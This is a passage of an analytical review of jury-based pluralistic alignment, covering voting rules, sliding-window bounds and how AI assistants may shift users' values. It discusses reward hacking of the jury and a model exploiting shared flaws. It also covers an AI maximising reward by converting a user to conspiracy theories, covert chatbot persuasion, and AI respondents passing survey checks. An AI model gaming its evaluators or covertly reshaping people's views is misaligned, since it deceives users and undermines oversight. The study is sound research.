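Freedman's October 2026 version tests the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Their values are weights on six moral foundations from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the average weights by hand, with two groups in each century and some random variation between individuals.

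| Century | Group | Share | Equality | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | Traditionalist | 75% | −1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 16th | Reformist | 25% | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20th | Traditionalist | 50% | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 20th | Liberal | 50% | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 21st | Progressive | 70% | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 21st | Conservative | 30% | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each simulated person made 20 comparisons between answers to the six fitting questions, and the pipeline used these comparisons to estimate that person's weights. The juries then voted on answers to three other questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Claude Opus 5 wrote ten answers to each question, including some deliberate near-duplicates. Two fresh copies of the same model rated how far every answer upheld or opposed each foundation, on a scale from −2 to 2.

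Some juries had 30 members from one century, and others had ten from each. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner under each rule.

The estimated weights reproduced the simulated people's true rankings well. The fitted and true reward models agreed on which of two answers was better in 91 per cent of cases for the 16th century, 86 per cent for the 20th and 90 per cent for the 21st. But the simulated people chose according to exactly the formula that the pipeline then fitted, which made their rankings easier to reproduce. Personal weights have so far added little with real people.

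All four rules chose the same answer in seven of the nine single-century cases but in only one of the three mixed ones. The most frequent winners, in outline, were:

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed: plurality, instant runoff | Mixed: Borda, Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, God set men over women | Give them the vote in orderly steps | Yes, without conditions | No, God set men over women | Give them the vote in orderly steps |
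| Is marriage a lifelong union headed by the husband? | Yes, he governs as a king does | Yes, he earns the final word by providing | No | Yes, he governs as a king does | Yes, he earns the final word by providing |
| Should the state try accused witches? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the two single-century cases where the rules differed, both from the 21st century, they picked different ways of saying no. The rules disagreed more substantively on the mixed juries. On women's rights, Freedman's main rule produced the 16th-century answer, while Borda and Copeland produced a compromise. This fits her suggestion that the rule matters more when jurors differ more. But with only twelve cases, a gap at least this wide between the two kinds of jury would appear about one time in four even if the mix of jurors made no difference.

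The answer also depended on which jurors were drawn. Under instant runoff, the mixed jury's most frequent answer on marriage won in only 41 per cent of the 200 draws, each of 30 jurors from the same population.

The 20th-century jury's vote to put witches on trial shows how much these jurors differ from real people. In the countries Freedman seems to have in mind, many people in 1950 valued purity and respected authority, but hardly any wanted witch trials, because they didn't believe in witches. Weights on moral foundations can't represent a change in people's factual beliefs.

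The experiment shows that the voting stage runs and that its output depends on the jury and the voting rule. It doesn't test whether the pipeline can follow a change in values, because Freedman specified the reward functions instead of learning them from data, invented the annotators, and had no real opinions from two dates to compare. She writes that the winner chosen by a homogeneous group "largely follows by construction". An earlier version of the paper used PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings, alongside simulated historical annotators.

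### Whether a jury is harder to fool

Freedman argues that a jury should resist reward hacking, in which an AI system finds outputs that score well without being what people want. An answer that exploits a flaw in one juror's reward model still has to do well with the other jurors, and a record of the ballots would show if an answer did suspiciously well with a few jurors and badly with the rest. The language model also can't decide the outcome directly, because it only proposes candidates.

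No experiment in the paper tests this argument. It is strongest if the jurors' errors are independent, but the jurors all use the same reward functions and embeddings. If the reward function for care wrongly gives higher scores to answers with a confident tone, every juror with a positive weight on care will overrate those answers, and adding jurors who share this error won't reduce it.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the system is optimized to win the jury's votes. Picking the best of ten answers is mild optimization, since the language model hasn't learned anything about the jurors. If a developer later trained the model to win votes, it would have many more chances to find a flaw the jurors share. Whoever controls the candidate answers can also influence the result, because adding a well-chosen near-duplicate can change the winner under several voting rules.

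### Who chooses the jurors and the rule

In the experiment, Freedman chose jurors at random, with equal numbers from each century. She leaves better methods to future work and mentions justified representation, which guarantees representation to every sufficiently large group. If jurors were drawn at random from the whole population, a group making up 2 per cent of it would be missing from 55 per cent of 30-member juries.

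Scoring takes so little computing that the city could let its entire pool of 1,000 reward models vote on every question. The answer would then no longer depend on which models were drawn. The city would still have to recruit a representative pool and decide when to retire old jurors, and a small group could still lose every vote.

Somebody also has to define the population. For a rule about dogs, it is presumably the co-operative's members, but who should count is less clear when an AI system helps run an organ exchange. Patients, donors, doctors and the public that pays all have a claim. Giving each group a third or a quarter of the seats is a political decision, even if the arithmetic that follows is neutral.

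The choice of voting rule is political for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, results in voting theory suggest that no voting method is best in every situation. In the streets example, an official who chose the rule after seeing the ballots could get any of the three answers. The city should therefore fix and publish the rule in advance, along with how it draws jurors and breaks ties.

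Freedman counts openness among the pipeline's main advantages. An auditor can see how each juror ranked the answers and recount the votes, which is impossible when a single reward model is trained on everyone's comparisons. But she warns in her ethical statement that, without enough transparency and public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes". A recount can confirm that the city applied its rule correctly to the ballots, but not that the jury was representative.

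An audit also can't confirm that the ballots express what those people think. In the experiment, an auditor can see that a juror gives authority a weight of 1.2. Freedman notes that learned reward functions have no such built-in meaning, so in practice the auditor might see only a weight of 1.2 on function number four. A more useful audit would ask some participants to rank the actual candidate answers themselves. If their rankings often differ from the ones their reward models submitted, the vote only appears democratic.

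### Answers the jury never sees

With any jury and any rule, the winner must be one of the candidates, which come from a language model that the pipeline never updates. Suppose residents have come to prefer closing streets only at weekends. New jurors might all rank that answer first, but they can't choose it if the model doesn't write it.

How often this happens depends on how likely the model is to produce the answer. If each candidate independently has a 20 per cent chance of proposing weekend closures, at least one of ten will do so 89 per cent of the time. If each has a 1 per cent chance, that falls to about 10 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take 299 candidates, which at the earlier price adds about $1.34 to each query. Alignment training can make the problem worse because it tends to concentrate a model's output on a few high-scoring answers, as Halpern and colleagues describe.

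Asking for answers that differ on chosen moral dimensions helps with known disagreements. It is less useful when those dimensions don't distinguish between two positions, such as closing a street every day and closing it only on Sundays. For questions that come up often, the city could invite residents to submit their own answers, which would compete with the model's on the same ballot.

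## How far a jury can lag behind the population

A jury's ballots are only as current as the comparisons they are based on. In her experiment, Freedman drew jurors from whole centuries, which is too coarse for a city that updates its assistant every few months. For regular use, she proposes a sliding-window jury, which adds new jurors at fixed intervals and drops old ones. She also proves a limit on its tracking error, the distance between the jury's values and the population's current values.

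### Recruiting and retiring jurors

The developer repeats four steps in every period, which could be a month or a year:

1. Recruit *N* new people from the current population.
2. Ask each of them to make a fixed number of comparisons.
3. Fit their weights and add their reward models to the pool.
4. Remove the reward models of everyone who joined ω or more periods ago.

The number ω is the length of the window. For simplicity, Freedman assumes that the whole pool votes, so the jury has ω*N* members. If the city recruits 100 people a quarter and keeps them for ten quarters, it has 1,000 jurors, and each quarter 100 newcomers replace the 100 longest-serving jurors.

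### Comparing a jury with a population

Someone who gives care a weight of 2 and authority a weight of 1 ranks answers in the same order as someone with weights of 4 and 2, because doubling both weights doubles every score. The size of the weights partly reflects how consistently a person chooses, but a ballot depends only on the ratio between them.

Freedman therefore divides each person's weights by their overall length. Weights of 2 and 1 become 0.89 and 0.45, and so do weights of 4 and 2. Each person is now a point on a sphere of radius 1 that shows the direction of their values. The distance between two people ranges from 0, when their values have the same direction, to 2, when their values are exactly opposite. A population is a set of these points.

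She compares two clouds using the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each cloud were a heap of earth, this would be the smallest average distance the earth would have to move to turn one heap into the other.

The distance depends on how many people change their opinion and how far they move. Suppose each of the city's residents holds one of two opinions about closing a street to cars, represented by directions 60 degrees apart, which puts them 1 unit apart. If support falls from 55 to 54 per cent, the least movement that could produce this change is 1 per cent of the population moving 1 unit, so the distance is 0.01. If the two opinions were exact opposites, they would be 2 units apart, and the same fall would give a distance of 0.02.

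### The bound in three steps

Freedman assumes that the population moves by at most δ in each period. Her bound is then

$$\text{tracking error} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\omega N}\sum_{i} \lVert \hat{u}_i - u_i \rVert}_{\text{estimation}} \;+\; \underbrace{W_1(\tilde{\mu}, \bar{\mu})}_{\text{sampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Here $u_i$ is juror *i*'s true direction, and $\hat{u}_i$ is the direction the developer fitted. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, $\tilde{\mu}$ is the jury if every fit were perfect, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the population averaged over all periods in the window.

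The proof uses the triangle inequality, the fact that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The bound has one term for each leg of the detour, which runs from the fitted jury to the perfectly fitted jury, then to the average population of the window, and then to today's population.

**Estimation.** Moving each juror from the fitted direction to the true one turns the fitted jury into the perfectly fitted one, and the average distance moved is the average gap between those directions. The Wasserstein distance between the two juries is the smallest average distance over all ways of moving one onto the other, so it can't exceed that gap.

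This term shrinks when each person makes more comparisons or better-chosen ones, but not when more jurors are added, because the average gap stays the same. People's inconsistency also adds to it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9 per cent of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but the difference suggests that a developer should ask people how strong their preferences are.

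**Sampling.** Even with perfect fits, 1,000 jurors won't exactly match the population they came from. Freedman leaves this term as is because its size depends on how the developer recruits. The term shrinks as the jury grows, whether the developer recruits more jurors per period or uses a longer window.

The newest jurors come from today's population, so they do not lag behind it. Those from the previous period lag by at most δ, those from the period before by at most 2δ, and the oldest by at most (ω − 1)δ. The jury's average lag, or staleness, is therefore at most (ω − 1)δ/2. For example, if support for closing the street falls by one point a quarter from 55 to 46 per cent, a ten-quarter window averages 50.5 per cent. That is 4.5 points above current support, which matches the formula: 9 × 0.01/2 = 0.045.

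A shorter window reduces staleness but also leaves fewer jurors. The sliding jury's staleness has a ceiling. If the city instead recruited 1,000 people once and kept them, its jury would be staler than the sliding one after five quarters, and the gap would keep growing as long as opinion kept moving in the same direction.

### Choosing the window

To find the best window, the developer needs to know how fast the sampling error falls as the jury grows. Halving the error takes four times as many people when estimating a single percentage, but far more when estimating a cloud of directions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) proves that the error for a cloud eventually shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/s}$, where *n* is the sample size and *s* can be any number above the number of dimensions the cloud occupies. With six reward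 functions, the sphere has five dimensions, so at an *s* of 5.5, halving the error takes about 45 times as many jurors.

Their theorem covers simple random samples, whereas a sliding-window jury has exactly *N* people from each period. Freedman expects the same rate but doesn't prove it. If the sampling error is exactly $(\omega N)^{-1/5.5}$, *N* is 100 and δ is 0.01, the two terms that depend on the window are:

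| Window (periods) | Sampling | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.433 |
| 5 | 0.323 | 0.020 | 0.343 |
| 10 | 0.285 | 0.045 | 0.330 |
| 20 | 0.251 | 0.095 | 0.346 |
| 40 | 0.221 | 0.195 | 0.416 |

The best window is ten periods, though halving or doubling it raises the total by at most 5 per cent. Recruiting ten times as many people each period would lower the best achievable total only to 0.230.

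When values change faster, old jurors go out of date sooner and the best window is shorter:

| Drift per period | Best window | Sampling | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 40 | 0.221 | 0.039 | 0.260 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.285 | 0.045 | 0.330 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.313 | 0.050 | 0.363 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.355 | 0.050 | 0.405 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.382 | 0.050 | 0.432 |

All these figures depend on assumed constants. The theorem gives the rate at which sampling error falls, not its size, and the example multiplies that rate by 1. A constant of 2 would lengthen the best window at a drift of 0.01 from 10 periods to 19. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, works out constants that hold for every population. Converted to distances on this sphere, they guarantee only that the average sampling error for 1,000 jurors is at most about 3. No two points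 on the sphere are more than 2 apart, so this worst-case bound is uninformative for a jury of that size. The error is probably smaller for real populations, since Weed and Bach show that it falls faster when the data really varies in fewer dimensions.

Even the illustrative total of 0.33 is large. The city would get the same distance if every juror's direction were wrong by 19 degrees, or if a sixth of the jurors held the exact opposite of the values they should. The total also leaves out errors in estimating jurors' values. For example, the newcomer whose three comparisons gave her weights of 0.39 on care and −0.80 on authority would be 0.33 from her true direction if she valued care as strongly as she disliked deference to authority.

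The developer also doesn't know δ in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call it unrealistic to assume that she does, and offer a method that works without it. The method compares the newest data with a set twice as large that reaches further back. It repeats the comparison, doubling both sets each time, until they differ by more than sampling error could explain, and then keeps the smaller one. The city could compare its newest 100 jurors with its newest 200, then 200 with 400, and so on.

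Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error. Their guarantee also depends on how far the population has been from its present position, not on the sum of its steps. If support for closing the street alternates between 50 and 51 per cent, old jurors are off by at most one percentage point, but Freedman's formula adds up the steps as if they all went in the same direction.

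The proof assumes that sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, which fits the share of jurors who prefer one answer to another better than it fits the whole cloud. The best window is also shorter for a single share than for the whole cloud. With 100 recruits and one point of drift a quarter, it is about nine months.

### When the premises fail

The bound assumes a limit on drift per period, which seems reasonable most of the time. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of how opinions spread, cites a large study of the European Social Survey in which the distribution of answers varied less from year to year than between countries or topics. But opinion can also jump, as it did when Finnish support for joining NATO rose from under 30 per cent in January 2022 to more than half by the end of February, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Finns may have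 revised their estimate of the danger more than their values, but an assistant with jurors from before the invasion would still have been out of date.

Suppose a population that normally stands still moves by 0.2 in one quarter. The theorem still holds with δ at 0.2, but for a ten-quarter window it allows a staleness of up to 0.9, which is too loose to be useful. The same proof gives a tighter bound if we count each quarter's movement separately. Just after the jump, nine of the ten groups of jurors are out of date, so staleness is at most 0.18. This bound falls by 0.02 a quarter, reaching zero after nine more quarters. With a three-quarter window, it starts at 0.13 and reaches zero after two more quarters. A window suited to slow drift is therefore a poor choice when values shift suddenly, and a developer who sees the newest jurors differ sharply from the rest should shorten it at once.

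The bound also assumes that recruits are drawn at random from the population, which is rarely true of the people who supply preference data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project with more than 13,000 volunteers, of whom 89.1 per cent identified as male. Their median age was 26. If the people who sign up differ from the population by a distance *b*, the proof has a fourth distance to add, and the bound grows by *b*. Recruiting more people or changing the window does not reduce *b*.

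A larger sample can even do harm by making a wrong figure look precise. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37 per cent. The smaller one had 2,700 respondents but a more careful design, and its average error was 14 per cent.

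Some recruits may be AI systems rather than people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that gave coherent answers and passed the usual quality checks. This shows that an AI can pass as a survey respondent, but not how often that happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a later study that found no such infiltration yet. Two of that study's authors work for Prolific, which supplies survey participants. An outside researcher called the work rigorous but considered coordinated fraud by humans a broader problem.

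Finally, the bound doesn't account for values outside the reward basis, so if residents came to care about hens, the calculated tracking error could still be zero.

### Close in values, different in decisions

In the street example, 46 per cent of residents now favour the closure and 54 per cent oppose it. A ten-quarter jury with perfect fits and sampling has 50.5 per cent in favour, so it votes to close the street. Its tracking error is only 0.045, but residents would decide the opposite. Changing the voting rule wouldn't help, because there are only two answers.

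Any tracking error above zero, however small, can change which option wins. If 49.9 per cent of residents favour the closure and 50.1 per cent of jurors do, the distance is only 0.002, but the jury reaches the opposite decision. A jury with 65 per cent in favour when the population has 80 per cent is much further away, at 0.15, yet reaches the same decision as the population.

Weed and Bach give an equivalent definition of the Wasserstein distance as the largest possible difference between two groups' averages on any score that differs between two people by no more than the distance between their directions. A jury within 0.045 of the population is therefore guaranteed to have an average within 0.045 of the population's on any such score. A vote isn't such a score, because a juror's ballot switches completely when that juror's direction crosses the line between preferring one answer and the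 other.

What matters for a decision is the tracking error compared with the margin of victory. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, define the margin as the smallest number of votes that would have to change to produce a different winner. They prove that the number of voters a pollster must sample to find the true winner grows with the inverse square of the margin. For a two-way vote with no drift, a random jury picks the population's choice 95 per cent of the time if it has about:

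| Population's split | Jurors needed |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | 65 |
| 55–45 | 270 |
| 52–48 | 1,700 |
| 51–49 | 6,800 |

With more than two answers, the number of voters needed can also depend on the voting rule. Bhattacharyya and Dey show that for plurality it doesn't grow with the number of answers. For instant runoff, Freedman's main rule, the smallest number of voters they prove sufficient grows roughly with the cube of the number of answers. They don't show that instant runoff needs that many, but it has more rounds in which a close count can go the wrong way.

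Very close results occur in practice. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to their votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could change which model came first. They searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so removing the same number at random would seldom change the leader. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, were much more robust.

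The city can easily check for this lag, because every ballot includes the date its juror joined. If the newest jurors and the whole pool choose different answers, or if the margin is within sampling error, the assistant could present both positions instead of picking one. For an important decision, the city could ask residents directly. The newest group shouldn't decide alone, because with 100 members its result can easily be off by 10 percentage points.

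### Measuring the drift

To estimate δ, a developer needs answers to the same questions from fresh random samples at several dates. Existing surveys are a cheap place to start. For questions with ordered answers, Saha and colleagues calculate the Wasserstein-1 distance between two years by adding up the differences between the running totals and dividing by the length of the scale. Suppose the shares choosing "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good" go from 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent to 30, 30, 25 and 15 per cent over five years. The running totals after the first three answers differ by 10, 10 and 5 percentage points, which add up to 25 points, or 0.25. Dividing by the scale's length of three steps gives 0.083, or about 0.017 a year.

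That figure measures drift in answers to one question, but the bound needs drift in directions on the sphere, so the developer can't use it directly. She has to fit weights for people recruited at different dates and measure the distance between the groups. Sampling error is again a problem, because two samples from the same population never match exactly. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, point out that the resulting overestimate doesn't vanish as the two populations become more alike. With 100 people in each group, it could easily be much larger than a drift of 0.01.

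One remedy is to compare two groups recruited in the same period, as the city did for its survey, and subtract the distance between them as a noise floor. Papp and Sherlock prove, for a closely related distance, that the corrected figure is on average no higher than the true one. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) proposes a permutation method, which shuffles the two samples together to estimate how much distance chance alone produces. Both corrections help show whether values have moved, but the developer needs an upper limit on δ for a guarantee, and a corrected figure that tends to be too low doesn't provide one. The δ in the theorem is also the largest step in any period, so an average over quiet years would understate it.

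Surveying the same people repeatedly instead measures how quickly individuals change. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes such data, with ratings of the same 52 preferences from seven surveys two weeks apart. But 86.9 per cent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

Freedman plans to base future simulations on historical polls. A researcher could also use those polls to test the sliding window directly, by drawing 100 respondents from each round of a long-running survey, forming a jury from the latest few rounds, and comparing its majority on each question with that of the full current sample. This would measure how far the jury lags behind real changes of opinion and how often the lag reverses a decision.

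## When the model changes the values it tracks

Historical polls could show how well a jury follows changes of opinion, but the people who answered those polls had never used the system being tested. A widely used assistant, by contrast, may influence the people whose views go into its next update.

Suppose 55 per cent of the city's residents oppose closing a street to cars and 45 per cent favour it. The assistant gives the majority's answer, and each year it persuades one in fifty of the remaining supporters to oppose the closure. After ten years, only about 37 per cent favour it. If the city surveys everyone every year, each update to the assistant accurately reflects residents' views, but the assistant has caused the entire change in those views. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this performative target shift, in which an AI system's actions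 alter the values by which people later judge it. ProgressGym's Coevolve task also allows for such influence, but only on simulated people.

### The same act, judged twice

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process scores everything an AI does with one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP has a separate reward function for each state of mind a person might be in. Its five parts are:

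- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- *A*, the actions open to the AI
- *T*, the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the AI's action
- $R_\theta$, the reward function of a person in state of mind θ

Because *T* covers the person as well as the world, an action can change the standard by which the person judges the next one.

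In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob gives being shown them a score of −100. But they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives the same act +100. If doing nothing scores zero and the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, showing him the theories totals zero after two steps and is positive from the third. The best policy by that measure is to convert him, although he objected at the start.

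The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, while the converted Bob would want the system to always show it. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under all of a person's possible reward functions. We can't resolve the ambiguity from the scores, because they could be identical if an AI coach persuaded someone who hated exercise to take up running, and most people would approve of that.

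### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which specifies differently which of a person's judgements the AI should satisfy.

| Notion | Judgement that counts | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so manipulation can pay at once |
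| Initial reward | The person's view at the start | Can lock in old views, or leave the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | The views the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on those views, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current view, but the AI may not alter how views develop | Often leaves the AI almost nothing to do |
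| Myopic reward | The current view, one step at a time | Still rewards influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, one of two notions the paper proposes, allows only policies whose results every possible version of the person would find at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the AI may end up doing nothing in his case.

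The initial-reward notion fails less obviously, because an AI can ignore a person's later views and still change them. Derek wants to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that serves his original ambition causes him to dislike being a poet, yet keeps encouraging him to be one.

Regular updates don't necessarily help either. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will tell anyone who asks that he wants more conspiracy theories. This is a serious objection to adaptive pluralistic alignment, which depends on asking people again.

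The APA pipeline avoids one of the incentives in the table. Its jury ranks ten answers to one question, and nothing in the procedure rewards an answer for making next year's jurors easier to please, so the procedure is close to myopic. But the model's answers can still influence people without that incentive, and a developer who chose between versions of the model by how satisfied users were a year later would bring the incentive back.

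The paper's small constructed examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows people's reward functions and how they change, though they point out that the difficulty remains even with that knowledge. They suggest that the same mathematics could describe a whole society's changing preferences, but leave that work to others.

### How far chatbots move people's views

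How much this matters in practice depends on how much AI systems influence people. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this on 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. For each act, they then talked with one of two chatbots. In half the conversations, the chatbot had instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5. In the other half, the second chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality.

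Ratings that the chatbot tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and reached 4.7 two weeks later. Those it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

The size of the effect is uncertain. People's answers are somewhat inconsistent, so an extreme rating tends to be followed by a more moderate one. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so some of the change might have happened without it. The comparison cases started near the middle on average, which makes them a weak check on this. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the result for raised ratings is based on only 26 people.

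An AI system can influence people's attitudes without having a conversation with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about social questions while an AI system suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' attitudes moved towards it. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model with many users could shift a population's position on a policy.

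In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject, which people using a chatbot for their own purposes may rarely bring up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search and other common features and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

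| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment, percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the full attitude scale, and the one-point shift could easily be chance. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards economics. The rarity of these mentions doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings to raise the subject heard more than twice as many arguments, but their attitudes shifted no more. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

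This is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, and it counts against the fear that a chatbot's instructions can reshape public opinion without people noticing. It is less reassuring about feedback, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, pushing people in different directions. An assistant with the same slant for everyone would push them all in one direction, on every subject at once. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years over which values usually change. None of these experiments tested whether an assistant that agrees with people keeps them from changing their minds, which is how value lock-in would most likely happen.

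### The lock-in hypothesis

Lock-in requires people and the AI to learn from each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues first model this as counting the same evidence twice. Each person makes private observations of some unknown quantity. One AI system gathers everyone's beliefs and reports a combined estimate, which each person treats as an independent second opinion even though it partly reflects their own belief. The AI then learns from the person's increased confidence and passes it on to everyone again.

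Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ how much weight each person gives the AI's. With *N* − 1 people and one AI, the group as a whole settles on a false answer if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows on each round trip from people to the AI and back. When the factor is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs genuine evidence, which accumulates only at a steady rate. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25 and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, it is 4 and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. A larger population doesn't necessarily push the factor above 1, because the weight given to each member usually falls as a group grows.

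The model concerns beliefs that are true or false, but questions about values may have no true answer. For values, it is therefore better evidence of how people could become overconfident and alike than of how they could become mistaken.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of the language model GPT-4.1 Nano, each given an opinion taken from an online debate forum. Another copy acted as an expert that summarised the 100 opinions and reported back. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale.

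But language models are poor at simulating how people change their beliefs, as *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found when it compared 391 people's reactions to comments with those of models given each person's profile. Simulated agents can also converge without any feedback. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), agents working alone for ten rounds lost 44 per cent of the variance in their opinions, nearly all of it by the second round, while agents in groups lost 70 to 86 per cent. Some of the convergence in any such simulation therefore probably comes from the language model itself.

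### Evidence from real conversations

The third part of *The Lock-in Hypothesis* uses WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and arranged them in a tree with similar concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be on the tree.

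If the loop is real, diversity should fall over time, and it should start falling faster when a new model version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. The evidence for the first prediction was mixed, with the diversity of value-related concepts falling among GPT-4 users but rising among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The evidence for the second was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes with enough data. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

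People can type about a narrower range of subjects without their values becoming less varied. They may also use a new version for different things because it is better at some tasks. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, say they aren't certain why the drops occur, and ask for randomised trials. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) also reports that no one has studied the complete loop, in which people's increasingly similar output trains the next system.

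### When user and assistant fall behind together

Google DeepMind's Tomašev and colleagues consider a different danger, in which the AI slows people down. The personal assistants in their simulation also pull users back towards the values they have learned from them. Meanwhile, the environment changes, and with it the values that would serve people best. If summers keep getting hotter, for example, residents may gain from valuing shade more and parking less. Leaving out social influence and random variation, the changes at each step are

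$$\Delta V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \Delta M = \lambda(V - M)$$

*V* stands for the user's values, *M* for the assistant's model of them, and *E* for the values that suit the environment. α is the strength of the assistant's influence, *w* is how fast the user adapts from experience, and λ is the assistant's learning rate.

Suppose the environment drifts by 0.002 per step, λ is 0.1 and *w* is 0.05. Eventually, the environment, the user and the assistant all move at the same speed. The assistant closes a tenth of its gap to the user at each step, so it must trail the user by 0.02 to move by 0.002. If the assistant has no influence, the user must trail the environment by 0.04, because 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. If α is 0.1, the assistant pulls the user back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step. The environment must then pull the user forward by 0.004 per step, so the user's lag doubles to 0.08.

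For a drift of *v* per step, the general results are

$$\text{user's lag} = \frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v, \qquad \text{assistant's lag} = \frac{\alpha+\lambda+w}{\lambda w}\,v, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The table applies them with the same drift and user adaptation. The last column, calculated from the same equations, gives the number of steps needed to halve the user's remaining lag after a sudden change in the environment, once the first few steps have passed.

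| Influence α | Learning rate λ | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Gap between them | Steps to halve the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 32 |
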